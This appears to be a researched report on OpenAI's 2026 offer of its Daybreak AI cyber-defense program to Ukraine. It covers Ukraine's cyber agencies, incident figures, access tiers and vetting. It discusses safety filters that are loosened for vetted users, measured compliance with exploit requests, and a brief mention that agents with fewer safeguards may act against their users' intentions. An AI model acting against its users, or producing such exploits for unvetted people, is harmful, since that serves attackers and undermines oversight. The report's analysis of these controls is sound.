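# Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation and its partnerships with Western AI firms for cyber defense

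## The ministry, Ukraine's cyber defenders and the attacks they face

On 23 September 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it would give Ukraine's government access to Daybreak, its program of AI tools for people who defend computer networks. OpenAI's partner is the Ministry of Digital Transformation, and the stated purpose is to defend civilian infrastructure. The agreement matters because it gives a government at war some of the strongest software yet built for finding security flaws, and because attackers could use the same abilities.

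### The ministry

President Volodymyr Zelensky's first government created the ministry in 2019, largely around Mykhailo Fedorov, who had run the digital side of Zelensky's election campaign. Its task was to move the state's dealings with citizens online. The best-known result is Diia, a smartphone app and web portal that Ukrainians use to carry their identity documents, apply for benefits and register businesses. The ministry also built state registers, courted the IT industry and took on telecoms policy. The business newspaper Економічна правда, in *Кінець епохи Мінцифри?* ("The end of the digital ministry's era?"), judged that the ministry's influence rested heavily on Fedorov's political weight and direct access to the president.

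After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the ministry's work expanded well beyond public services. Displaced people received payments through Diia, and homeowners used it to report war damage. Within days of the invasion, Fedorov publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink satellite terminals and called for volunteers to join an "IT Army", which went on to attack Russian websites. Later the ministry helped raise money for drones and set up Brave1, a state platform that funds defense start-ups. Its officials became the first contact for foreign technology companies, which probably explains why OpenAI's agreement was made through this ministry rather than an agency with a larger formal role in cybersecurity.

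Fedorov no longer runs the digital ministry. He became defense minister in January 2026, and Zelensky dismissed him from that post in July (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government shake-up*). His deputy at the digital ministry, Oleksandr Borniakov, ran it as acting minister but never gathered the votes in parliament for a full appointment. In mid-July parliament chose Oksana Ferchuk, the first head from outside Fedorov's founding team, according to Економічна правда. She spent most of her career at telecoms, television and delivery companies. She joined the defense ministry as an adviser in 2022 and was its deputy minister for digital transformation in the year before her appointment. She had led the digital ministry for two months when OpenAI made its announcement.

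### Who defends the networks

The ministry's formal role in Ukraine's cyber defense is a seat on the National Cybersecurity Coordination Center, the cybersecurity working body of the National Security and Defense Council, which the president chairs. The ministry is not the country's main cyber defender, and in law it is not among the main ones. The Council's yearly review, *Огляд національної системи кібербезпеки України 2025*, sets out the division of labor and lists ten principal cybersecurity bodies. Eight are military or law-enforcement organizations, and the other two are the central bank and the foreign ministry.

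The State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (the State Service) is at the center of Ukraine's cyber defense system. It sets the rules for protecting government systems and critical infrastructure, the systems that essential services such as power, water, hospitals and telecommunications depend on. It also runs CERT-UA, the national team for responding to cyber incidents. When someone breaks into a city council's mail server, CERT-UA helps to establish what happened and remove the intruder, and then warns others. CERT-UA tracks groups of attackers under code numbers such as UAC-0002, its label for Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence.

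A sister body, the State Cyber Protection Centre, monitors state institutions and critical facilities through sensors placed inside their networks. The sensors send signs of suspicious activity to a round-the-clock operations center (State Cyber Protection Centre, *The Cyber Incident Response Operations Centre has published its annual report*, 2026). According to the Council's review, there were 93 sensors in 2025, and more than 46,500 servers and workstations were under closer monitoring.

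The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) is the country's domestic security and counterintelligence agency and answers to the president. It hunts spies and saboteurs in cyberspace, opens criminal cases against them, and covertly tests whether critical facilities are ready for an attack.

Private companies own a good part of Ukraine's critical information infrastructure. The law requires operators to protect their systems, to detect and record incidents and, in specified cases, to report them to CERT-UA. If a hospital's server or a power company's control software needs repair, the operator has to do it or pay someone who can.

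The ministry directs very little of this. It controls its own systems, including Diia, and in 2025 it set up a directorate for cyber protection and cloud services. It does not command the SBU or the private operators, and CERT-UA takes its orders from the State Service. It is unclear whether the digital minister currently has some political oversight of the State Service on the Cabinet's behalf, but that would not amount to running its investigations.

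Legislation in 2025 widened the gap by giving the State Service power to issue binding orders to the owners of information systems and critical facilities. A Cabinet resolution that December set out how to search those systems for flaws and disclose the results. These rules had therefore already placed the work that OpenAI wants to speed up outside the ministry. They also bar a state body from putting the same person in charge of cybersecurity and digital transformation, presumably because someone who wants to launch a service quickly is a poor judge of whether it is safe.

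The ministry is therefore a broker. It can sign agreements for the tools, but most of their value depends on people who work elsewhere. According to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, public bodies cannot match private-sector salaries and lack qualified staff, and regional offices trail so far behind Kyiv in equipment and skills that attackers use them as a way in. Foreign aid fills part of the gap, though the American share has shrunk since USAID's programs closed, a loss Burgess laments in *Ukraine's enduring cyber defense*.

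### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a method that uses the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

A flaw in WinRAR, a common program for unpacking compressed files, shows how a vulnerability, an exploit and a patch relate. The vulnerability, present in some versions, let a specially made archive write files outside the folder the user had picked. The exploit was an archive that showed the victim the expected documents while placing a hidden file in the Windows Startup folder, whose contents run at the next login. The patch was a corrected version of WinRAR. Details of the flaw became public in August 2025, and by September CERT-UA was finding the exploit in emails to Ukrainian targets, according to *Cyber Threats*, a report on the second half of that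 year by the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection of Ukraine. One Russian group used the exploit first, and several others copied it. A patch protects only the machines on which it is installed, so once a flaw is public, attackers can try to write exploits before everyone has installed the patch.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Developers build such models for many kinds of work, not only security. A frontier model can look for vulnerabilities because it can read and write computer code, much as it reads and writes English.

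### How many attacks, and what the number means

OpenAI's announcement cited nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. dev.ua's *In 2025, the number of hostile cyberattacks increased by 37%* (2026) gives the exact figure as 5,927, or about 16 a day. 112.ua's *Cyber Threats in Ukraine* includes earlier totals, and Компьютерное Обозрение's *На 10% зросла кількість опрацьованих CERT-UA кіберінцидентів в першому півріччі* (2026) has the newest, for the first half of 2026.

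| Period | Incidents CERT-UA handled | Average per day | Change on the same period a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,541 | 7 | |
| 2024 | 4,315 | 12 | +69.8% |
| 2025 | 5,927 | 16 | +37.4% |
| January–June 2026 | 3,309 | 18 | +9.6% |

The number of incidents rose again in 2025, but more slowly than before. It fell slightly in the second half of the year, from 3,018 to 2,909, the first such drop since the full-scale invasion began. CERT-UA attributed the year's increase partly to more intense attacks and partly to better detection and a public more willing to report incidents, so the rise does not reflect Russian effort alone.

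Journalists have used several words for the same figure. InternetUA's *Компанія OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026), which drew on the BBC, reported that Ukraine recorded almost 6,000 "cyberattacks" and, a few lines later, nearly 16 "attempts" a day. Neither word fits well. Ukraine's cybersecurity law, as parliament passed it in 2017, defined an incident broadly as an event that endangers a system, whether it is accidental or shows signs of a possible attack. In practice, an incident is roughly a case that CERT-UA has registered and worked on, and one case can include many attempts. For example, CERT-UA at first treated a series of break-ins through the Roundcube mail program as a single incident, and gave the attackers their own code number only when the activity grew.

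Many incidents also involve no break-in. CERT-UA counts attempts to send malicious software separately from infections, and in 2025 it logged 2,058 such attempts and 988 infections. It also recorded 425 hijacked accounts and 1,727 cases of phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. The phishing figure was twice that of the year before. Phishing and attempts to send malicious software together made up nearly two thirds of the year's incidents, while infections and hijacked accounts made up perhaps a quarter.

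In 2025 CERT-UA rated the severity of one incident as critical, 11 as high and 5,839 as medium. Medium incidents made up 98.5% of the total, so the scale does little to distinguish a nuisance from a serious intrusion.

In the first half of 2026 the State Cyber Protection Centre processed 141.5 million raw security events from the networks it monitors. These led to about 9,500 alerts and, in the end, 248 incidents, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Державний центр кіберзахисту в першому півріччі опрацював 248 кіберінцидентів* (2026). Depending on what is counted, a politician could cite anything from a dozen attacks to millions.

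The SBU, which calls itself the SSU in English, keeps a separate count. It claims to have neutralized more than 14,000 large-scale attacks and incidents since February 2022, including more than 3,000 in 2025 (ArmyInform, *In 2025, SSU Cyber Specialists Repelled More Than 3,000 Enemy Cyberattacks*, 2026). CERT-UA surely handled some of the same events, so adding the two totals would count those events twice.

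Local authorities had the most incidents in 2025, with 2,115, followed by central government organizations with 1,170 and the security and defense sector with 1,039. Energy had 279 and medicine 95. OpenAI's announcement singled out hospitals, energy and telecommunications, though medicine and energy together made up only about 6% of the year's incidents. They still need protection, because one serious attack on a power company does more harm than many phishing emails to village councils. The military figure is too low because military units handle many incidents themselves without CERT-UA learning of them. In *Head of SSSCIP*, an interview with Estonia's cybersecurity authority, RIA, Brigadier General Oleksandr Potii, who heads the State Service, described a shift during 2025 toward spying on the armed forces and the defense industry.

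Ukraine is among the most attacked countries by any of these measures. Microsoft ranked it third in the world in 2026, behind the United States and Israel, and first in Europe (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is third in world for cyberattacks after US and Israel*).

The methods of attack matter more than the totals when judging a tool that finds flaws in software. InternetUA's *Кібератаки хакерів на українців зосередилися на чотирьох напрямках* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the spread of malicious software made up 33% of incidents, social engineering (deceiving people so that they let the attacker in) 31%, infections 15% and compromised systems 4.5%. It also relays CERT-UA's view that attackers now rely less on technical complexity than on deception and trust. Some attackers built web pages that imitated CERT-UA and offered visitors a "security update" that gave the attacker remote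 control of the machine. Russian groups have also begun to use AI to make their lures more convincing. Patching does not stop an employee from installing a program at a stranger's request. But the categories overlap. The WinRAR archives, for example, arrived by email and worked only if someone opened them on a machine that still had the flaw. The published figures do not show how many incidents better patching would have prevented.

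### Kyivstar and the railways

On the morning of 12 December 2023, the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, went down in a cyberattack. About 24 million subscribers lost calls and mobile internet. Bank terminals that relied on Kyivstar SIM cards stopped working, and air-raid warning systems failed in parts of the Sumy region. Chief executive Oleksandr Komarov said the company had switched off parts of its network to keep the attackers from going further.

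Illia Vitiuk, who then headed the SBU's cybersecurity department, gave Reuters the fullest public account in January 2024. He said the attackers had been inside Kyivstar's network since at least May 2023 and had probably had full access since November. They then wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers, which he said "completely destroyed the core of a telecoms operator". He was fairly sure Sandworm was responsible. Voice service started to return on 13 December, and the company declared all services restored on 20 December, eight days after the attack. Kyivstar's parent company, VEON, later estimated that compensating customers with free service would reduce revenue by about 3.6 billion hryvnias, or roughly $95 million. Vitiuk said the attack had little effect on the armed forces because they did not depend on Kyivstar's network.

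Komarov said the attackers got in through an employee's compromised account. If he was right, searching for software flaws would not have kept them out, but it might have slowed them once they were inside. An intruder who starts with one employee's login needs much more access to control the whole network, and often gains it partly by exploiting unpatched flaws inside the network. Nobody has published the route the attackers took at Kyivstar. The company most obviously lacked a way to notice someone who had been inside for half a year.

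The second attack struck Ukrainian Railways on 23 March 2025. With civilian flights grounded since the invasion, trains are the main way to travel long distances in Ukraine. The attack knocked out online ticketing and left long lines at the stations. ThreatBeat's *Ukrainian defenders report rise in Russian cyberattacks* (2025) describes the disruption and attributes this attack to Sandworm as well. The trains kept running because the railway had prepared backup procedures after earlier attacks, and online sales resumed on 27 March. Judging by the date and the damage, this may well be the one incident that CERT-UA rated critical in 2025.

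It is not publicly known how the attackers got into the railway's systems, so people outside the investigation can't tell whether searching for flaws would have stopped them. The other of the two best-known attacks probably began with a stolen account, so neither is strong evidence for the value of vulnerability hunting.

From late September 2025, a group that CERT-UA labels UAC-0250 broke into Zimbra mail servers through two vulnerabilities that required no click or other mistake by the user. It took the contents of mailboxes, the organization's address book and the backup codes for two-step login. Training staff to spot suspicious emails does not prevent this kind of attack. Only a patch does, and someone has to find the flaw before it can be patched. Other attackers used a vulnerable Microsoft SharePoint server to get into a local network and encrypt the data. The State Service of Special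 Communications and Information Protection of Ukraine also described attackers returning to systems they had broken into before, apparently to check whether the old vulnerabilities were still open, which they sometimes were.

In the first half of 2026, Ukraine's State Cyber Protection Centre scanned the internet-facing systems of 85 organizations and recorded 1,746 vulnerabilities. Outdated or vulnerable components made up 44% of these, and configuration errors another 20%. Separate audits at 13 sites found 844 more shortcomings. Компьютерное Обозрение reported that by late July the institutions had fixed a quarter of what the Centre had found. Since conventional tools had already found more flaws than the institutions had repaired, a faster way of finding them will help only if it also speeds up repairs.

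## What OpenAI and Ukraine agreed in September 2026

OpenAI promised Ukraine tools for finding and repairing flaws, and the repair tools may prove more useful because Ukraine has a backlog of repairs. The rest of the agreement is less clear, since almost all the public information comes from a short company announcement and a BBC article. Both were published on 23 September, when OpenAI was still describing access as something it would provide.

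### From a general pledge to an offer

On 3 September OpenAI launched a program for defenders who lack the money and staff of large companies. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the company committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support. The program first covered American water utilities, grid operators, local governments and small banks. OpenAI said it intended to extend the program to partner countries "in the coming weeks", but did not name any. It made its offer to Ukraine on 23 September.

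OpenAI hurried because of what it calls the "defender's window", the time left before attackers have AI as good as the defenders'. That time may be short. OpenAI and its main rivals restrict the hacking abilities of their strongest models, but Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) described growing fears about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring their use. Some attackers already use commercial AI. On 10 September, news emerged of a spying operation against more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. UNITED24 Media's *OpenAI Gives Ukraine Daybreak Cyber Tool to Defend Critical Infrastructure From Cyberattacks* cites it as a case of hackers linked to Russia using commercial models against Ukrainian targets.

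The Russian trade site SecurityLab.ru reports in *ИИ OpenAI выходит на реальный киберфронт* (2026) that OpenAI ties the Ukrainian project to the same "window". Ukraine is therefore probably one of the partner countries OpenAI had in mind on 3 September, though OpenAI may have been talking to Kyiv well before then.

Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, announced the agreement on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly in New York. Artificial intelligence was a main topic of that year's session, according to InternetUA. Kushneruk does not work for the digital ministry, but OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and his consulate may well have handled some of the early talks. Who approached whom is not public.

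Baker had been courting other governments for months. Digital Today's *OpenAI CSO says GTAC broader than Anthropic's Glasswing* reports that she was in South Korea on 18 May, showing several ministries the company's newest security models. By September, defenders in France, Germany, Poland and other European countries were using OpenAI's models. Ukraine joined an existing program late, so OpenAI probably did not have to design much for it from scratch.

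OpenAI's other known dealings with Ukraine were small and had little to do with security. UNN's *Ukraine to receive grant from OpenAI for safe AI-assisted learning* reports the digital ministry's statement that WINWIN EdTech, a Ukrainian research center, was among 12 winners of OpenAI grants in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Its researchers are to study how technology affects learning in wartime. OpenAI's *Supporting independent journalism in Ukraine* describes a program the company set up to help ten news organizations try out AI in their work. Neither project is much evidence of a close relationship with the ministry, whose only known part in the grant was to announce it.

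### The terms and where they come from

OpenAI's post covers the purpose of the access and the kind of tools. The BBC reported the price and the model, the details that made the headlines. Unlike many other accounts, *OpenAI opens its Daybreak cyber defence programme to Ukraine* (Stan, 2026) separates OpenAI's statements from the BBC's reporting.

| Term | Source |
|---|---|
| Access to Daybreak for Ukraine's government, through the digital ministry | OpenAI |
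| The purpose is to defend civilian infrastructure | OpenAI |
| Tools to find vulnerabilities and to develop and test fixes | OpenAI |
| Access is free | The BBC, as relayed by Stan and InternetUA |
| Access includes the model GPT-5.6 Sol | The BBC, as relayed by Stan and UNITED24 Media |
| Verified teams receive training and technical support | OpenAI, as relayed by UNITED24 Media |

The "free" access may not be entirely free. In its general pledge, OpenAI promised "subsidized" access, which could leave the user with part of the bill. OpenAI has offered free use before. After attacks on US water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits for its models, along with Daybreak access and technical help. The Ukrainian offer may also have a cap. Searching large amounts of code with a frontier model can be expensive, so a low cap would matter a good deal.

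It is also unclear who gets the tools for free. InternetUA writes that access is free for government bodies, while SecurityLab.ru says it is for verified teams responsible for critically important systems. Many of those systems belong to private companies. If only government bodies get free access, a private power company or mobile operator would have to pay or rely on a government team to examine its software. OpenAI's phrase "Ukrainian teams" could mean either.

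Daybreak is the program through which approved users reach OpenAI's models and security products, and GPT-5.6 Sol is one of those models. InternetUA instead presents them as two components, a scanner and a language model. Зеркало.az's *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит Украине ИИ-систему для киберзащиты* (2026) says Kyiv will receive a "special version" of GPT-5.6 Sol. That could mean either of two models that OpenAI describes in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. One is GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, available under Daybreak Blue, the level for common defensive tasks. The other is GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained further for security. It is available under Daybreak Red, the level for more sensitive work.

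Blue seems the more likely level for Ukraine, because the BBC named the model that belongs to it and OpenAI recommends that most defenders start there. But SecurityLab.ru says the planned uses include checking whether an attacker could actually exploit a flaw, and OpenAI lists "exploit validation" under Red. Some Ukrainian teams may therefore end up with both levels, or start with Blue and apply for more.

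According to Digital Today, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that GTAC, the access scheme South Korea joined, always provides the latest models and is not tied to a particular one. If OpenAI treats Ukraine the same way, Ukraine would get newer models after GPT-5.6 Sol, the one available in September.

Nobody has described the training and technical support for Ukraine in any detail. The best guide is OpenAI's work in the United States, since the company had promised to extend "this model" abroad. It began a pilot there with MS-ISAC, an organization that shares threat information and other defenses among state and local bodies. A first group of public-sector and water-system defenders gets Daybreak access, guided training and direct help. They learn to check which of the AI model's findings are real, decide which to deal with first and organize the repairs. OpenAI hopes to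 expand the pilot after that.

Something similar would suit Ukraine, where regional offices are short of qualified staff, though it would not make up for the whole shortage. Axios points out that many critical infrastructure operators also need people who understand the physical equipment they are protecting. A model may propose a sound fix for a substation's software, but an engineer still has to judge whether installing it will interrupt the power.

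### What Ukraine is to give in return

Kushneruk described the cooperation as two-way. In SecurityLab.ru's paraphrase, OpenAI provides frontier models and training, and Ukrainian teams contribute their experience of responding to attacks under conditions that a laboratory can hardly reproduce. The site does not quote him directly or say where he spoke, so his exact words and how much he was promising remain uncertain. "Experience" could mean occasional meetings at which Ukrainians tell OpenAI what worked, or a regular supply of logs, malware samples and records of how the model performed. A regular supply would be far more useful to OpenAI but would also reveal much more about Ukrainian networks.

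According to the same article, Kushneruk thinks Ukraine needs speed most. He said people at CERT-UA have to work through thousands of logs and warnings, and that AI could sort them faster and pick out the dangerous activity. OpenAI's announcement, by contrast, was mainly about finding and fixing flaws in software. Kushneruk's emphasis fits Ukraine's incidents rather better, because reading logs quickly can catch an intruder who got in by deceiving someone, which a search for flaws often can't do. But if SecurityLab.ru reported him correctly, he overstated the danger by calling all of the year's incidents serious attacks, since CERT-UA rated very few of them above medium.

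### What is not public

Neither side is known to have released a contract, which is the biggest gap in the public record, and press accounts do not mention a signing. The two sides may have a detailed agreement, a short memorandum, or only OpenAI's standard terms of use with a ministry's approval.

It is also unknown how long Ukraine's free access will last. OpenAI aims for defenders to use up the $1 billion within six months of 3 September, by early March 2027. If Ukraine's access comes out of that money, the two sides may have to renegotiate soon, but if OpenAI is paying for it separately, the date does not affect Ukraine.

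No one has published the number of teams or their names either. CERT-UA and the State Cyber Protection Centre are the obvious candidates, since they do this kind of work for the whole government. The ministry might instead start with its own systems, such as Diia, where it can order repairs itself. That would be easier, but it would do little for the hospitals and power stations that OpenAI and the newspapers talked about. It is also unclear whether the ministry chooses the teams and OpenAI only checks them, or whether any Ukrainian operator may apply.

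A model has to read a program or log to examine it, and OpenAI's strongest models ordinarily run on computers the customer does not control. The source code of a state register, or a list of unrepaired flaws in a power company's network, would be very valuable to Russian intelligence. The published terms do not specify where OpenAI will process such material, how long it will keep it or which of its employees can see it.

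The last omission concerns the armed forces. OpenAI has consistently described the purpose as civilian. George Osborne, who heads OpenAI for Countries, its arm for working with governments, also spoke of "civilian infrastructure" in the statement that Stan quotes. But the phrase describes the systems to be protected and doesn't specify who may protect them. Defense and law-enforcement organizations can use Daybreak in general, and OpenAI counts some among the roughly 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces that were using it by early September.

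A rule against giving the tools to any military or law-enforcement organization would be awkward in Ukraine, because most of the principal cybersecurity bodies are such organizations. It would probably exclude the people who defend civilian networks. A more workable rule would limit which systems these bodies may examine. Daybreak restricts users to systems they have permission to work on, according to SecurityLab.ru, but that alone would not keep a military team away from a military network, because the army can give permission to test its own computers.

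### How far the arrangement had got

News reports described the event in different words. OpenAI wrote that it "will offer" access. SecurityLab.ru wrote that the company had reached an agreement with the ministry, and InternetUA wrote that OpenAI was handing over the system for free. *OpenAI даст Киеву доступ к своей программе кибербезопасности* (2026), from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, stayed closer to OpenAI's wording and mostly quoted it.

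An offer means only that OpenAI is willing to give Ukrainian teams access to its tools, while an agreement means that both sides have settled the terms. Access is active once a particular team has passed OpenAI's checks and is using the tools, and there is a result once that team has found or repaired something it would otherwise have missed.

The evidence from September shows an offer and makes some form of agreement very likely, because a consul general would be unlikely to stand beside a company official to announce something his government had not accepted. Baker said that Ukraine's "defenders need support now", but there is no evidence that any of them had the tools that day.

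South Korea's case suggests why there might be a delay. Digital Today explains that after OpenAI had confirmed the country as a partner, individual South Korean institutions still had to go through an authorization process, after which they could use the tools immediately. In Ukraine too, an agreement with the ministry may only allow teams to apply for vetting. It is unclear how long vetting would take in a country at war, where Russian intelligence would very much want to have someone on an approved team.

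*Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, which OpenAI published on 17 November, put NATO's use of its models at up to 300 billion tokens a month. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so the figure shows heavy use, but it does not measure how many flaws were fixed. Stan reports, citing OpenAI, that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used the company's models to identify vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions share, and that all of them have since been repaired.

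The September reports contain no such figures for Ukraine, which is unsurprising for a program on its first day. It is unclear whether any Ukrainian team has started work since then. If the State Cyber Protection Centre has access, an effect may appear first in its statistics on flaws found and repaired.

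## What Daybreak access gives an approved team

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the BBC named in its report on Ukraine, is available to the public. Ukrainian engineers could use it before the agreement and can still use it without OpenAI's approval, but the model answers more security requests from approved users. Under this system, which OpenAI calls trusted access, the company checks who users are and what work they do before giving them abilities it withholds from everyone else.

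### Why models refuse defenders

A Ukrainian administrator might give a model the code of a mail server and ask for a working exploit because she has to decide whether to take the server offline tonight. A Russian intelligence officer could send the same request word for word. A company that knows little about its customers can't tell the two requests apart, so it has to help both people or refuse both. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that defenders were meeting high refusal rates on all the leading models.

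OpenAI warns approved users that they may still run into filters and refusals. The filters run around its models and can block a request, slow it down or pass it to a different model. If a request gets through, the model can still refuse it because OpenAI trained the model to decline certain work.

Trusted access loosens the filters for most approved users. For a smaller group, OpenAI also supplies models it has trained to refuse less. OpenAI now describes the looser filters more cautiously. In August it wrote that Blue access "removes those guardrails", but in its current guide it promises only fewer refusals, with most safeguards still in place.

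### Blue, Red and the models behind them

OpenAI began its trusted-access program in February 2026. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer requests and could help analysts take apart malware without its source code, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program*. OpenAI showed the model to about fifty American officials at a closed event in Washington. It also briefed members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to UNN's *OpenAI presented a new AI-based cyber tool to the US government*.

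Daybreak followed in May and brought OpenAI's coding agent, trusted access and the work of outside security companies under one name. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) lists access agreements in place by 22 June with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and several EU institutions, but none with Ukraine.

The division into Blue and Red dates from 10 August. OpenAI has since added newer models, and by late November the levels looked like this:

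| Access | Intended work | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code review and patching, working out how someone might attack a system, general defense | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Ranking vulnerabilities, code review, malware analysis, writing rules to detect intruders, incident response, checking patches | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission), imitating a real attacker, writing and testing exploits, vulnerability research | The Blue models, newer general models including GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

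Newer models have reached Daybreak since the Ukrainian announcement, but Blue users can use Astra and both GPT-6.2 models only with the same safeguards as the public. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had delayed the original Astra after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, which probably explains these restrictions. OpenAI is working on a less restricted Astra for Blue. Until that version is available, a Blue team has to choose between a newer model and an older one that refuses fewer requests.

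GPT-6 Cyber has the most restricted access of the new models. The day after the Ukrainian announcement, *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the model was coming, along with a product to help organizations use it. OpenAI released it on 5 November and said in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it had trained the model to find exploitable flaws while keeping to the limits that researchers set. *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026) also describes stronger exploit-writing and restricted access.

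OpenAI has published refusal figures for the August models. As it explained when it introduced the two levels, its staff wrote advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, gaining higher privileges on a machine or combining several flaws into one attack, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
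| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

One sample request was for a tool that bypasses the Mac password store and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with the request. Security testers could use such a tool to show a client what an intruder might steal, but a thief could also use it on a stranger's laptop.

The requests behind these figures mostly belong under Red, which may be why Blue looks almost worthless. OpenAI gave no matching figure for ordinary defensive work, such as analyzing a malicious attachment, where Blue ought to make the most difference. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much a Blue team gains over a member of the public using the same model. The test also measured only whether a model complied with a request, not whether its answer worked.

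In OpenAI's tests, the specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was better at turning known flaws into exploits, but GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best on a harder exploit test under the standard limits. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote reports that were too short. A team that mainly wants to find and repair flaws therefore loses less by staying on Blue than the gap between 2% and 95% suggests.

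### Codex and the partner products

Approved teams can use Daybreak through ChatGPT, through Amazon's cloud or by connecting their own software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI recommends Codex, its coding agent. Codex can open files, run commands and change code over many steps, so it can work through a large program that someone would otherwise have to paste into a chatbot piece by piece.

OpenAI's Daybreak plugin for Codex has two parts, Defense Factory and Red Team. Defense Factory scans code continuously, investigates warnings from a team's other security tools and prepares patches for people to review. Red Team supports authorized attempts to break in.

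An agent with fewer safeguards can also do damage by itself. OpenAI acknowledges risks from misuse and from misalignment, in which a model acts against its users' intentions. It urges teams to run Codex in a mode that checks any action needing extra permissions before it happens. It also advises them to keep the agent away from sensitive live systems and the open internet. A power company following this advice would test a copy of its control software rather than the system running the grid.

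Organizations without their own approval can get some of the benefit through a security company. OpenAI had more than 35 partner products and services by early September, and its partners include Cisco, CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and IBM. OpenAI says a partner can either build certain model functions into a product its customers already use or have its own staff operate the model and give customers the results. The customer never gets direct access to the model, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

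This might suit a Ukrainian mobile operator that already buys protection from one of these companies and doesn't want to train its own staff. But the September announcement promised access for Ukrainian teams, and there is no sign that it covers a partner's fees.

### How a team gets in

Individuals, organizations and governments apply separately. OpenAI has explained the application process for organizations in the most detail. The process for governments is probably similar, though a ministry may be able to negotiate parts of it.

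An organization applies by filling out a form, where it may have to describe its security skills, the defensive work it plans and the account it wants to use. Persona, an identity-checking company, then emails the contact named on the form to ask for proof that the organization is genuine. OpenAI then separately checks whether the applicant is eligible and suitable, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

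OpenAI considers the risk, the purpose and how far the applicant could strengthen broader cybersecurity. The last criterion should favor a national response team over a small consultancy. Paying OpenAI does not guarantee approval, and approval for Blue does not include Red. Organizations on Red must also have staff sign in through one central system, and those using GPT-6 Cyber through their own software normally have to connect from internet addresses OpenAI has approved in advance.

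An approved team's administrator must turn on Daybreak for particular people or projects, because OpenAI leaves the settings off. Someone using Codex through a ChatGPT account must also turn on Daybreak before making a request. OpenAI suggests testing the setup by asking for a harmless demonstration of a publicly known flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. The test runs only on the team's own machine, and it succeeds if the attack works against the vulnerable version and fails against the patched one.

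OpenAI wants the first real task to be small, with one named person to run it and another to review it. Ukraine's digital ministry could reasonably start with a single part of Diia.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid account, pass an identity check and use a physical security key, a device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI also turns off password sign-in and ordinary email recovery for them. These rules make sense because anyone who steals an approved account also gets its looser safeguards. Hijacked accounts are a familiar problem for CERT-UA.

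### Promises and records

Approved users must agree to use Daybreak only for lawful security work on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They also accept a cyber abuse policy that prohibits harming a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The policy also prohibits otherwise legitimate work done maliciously or beyond the permission given.

OpenAI also limits Daybreak to an organization's internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services". This could be awkward in Ukraine, where CERT-UA and the State Cyber Protection Centre spend much of their time protecting other people's networks. If a hospital gave CERT-UA permission to examine its mail server, that would satisfy the rule about authorization, but the work might still count as an external service.

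OpenAI presumably has an answer to this, since ENISA has already used its models on software that many EU institutions share. The company may treat a national team's work for other public bodies as internal, or write special terms for governments. If it does neither, each hospital and power company would need its own approval or a partner.

OpenAI monitors how people use Daybreak and said in August that it was improving that monitoring. Its guides do not specify what it records or how long it keeps the records. Approval does not include zero data retention, OpenAI's term for an arrangement that limits its storage of customers' material. An organization has to request this separately and should confirm that it covers the right project before starting work. A project with zero data retention generally needs an additional arrangement to use GPT-6 Cyber, probably so that OpenAI can still look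 for misuse. A Ukrainian team would be wise to resolve these questions before it uploads the code of a state register.

### How a team can lose access

OpenAI has published clear rules on when it withdraws access only for individuals. They lose approval if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying key, and can also lose it if they move to a plan that doesn't qualify. Even after fixing the problem, the user must apply again, and OpenAI may refuse. If the problem was account security, the user must also repeat the identity check. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed identity check or explain why it failed.

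Users can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI removed some individual Blue accounts after finding an error in its verification process. It apologized and told the users to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

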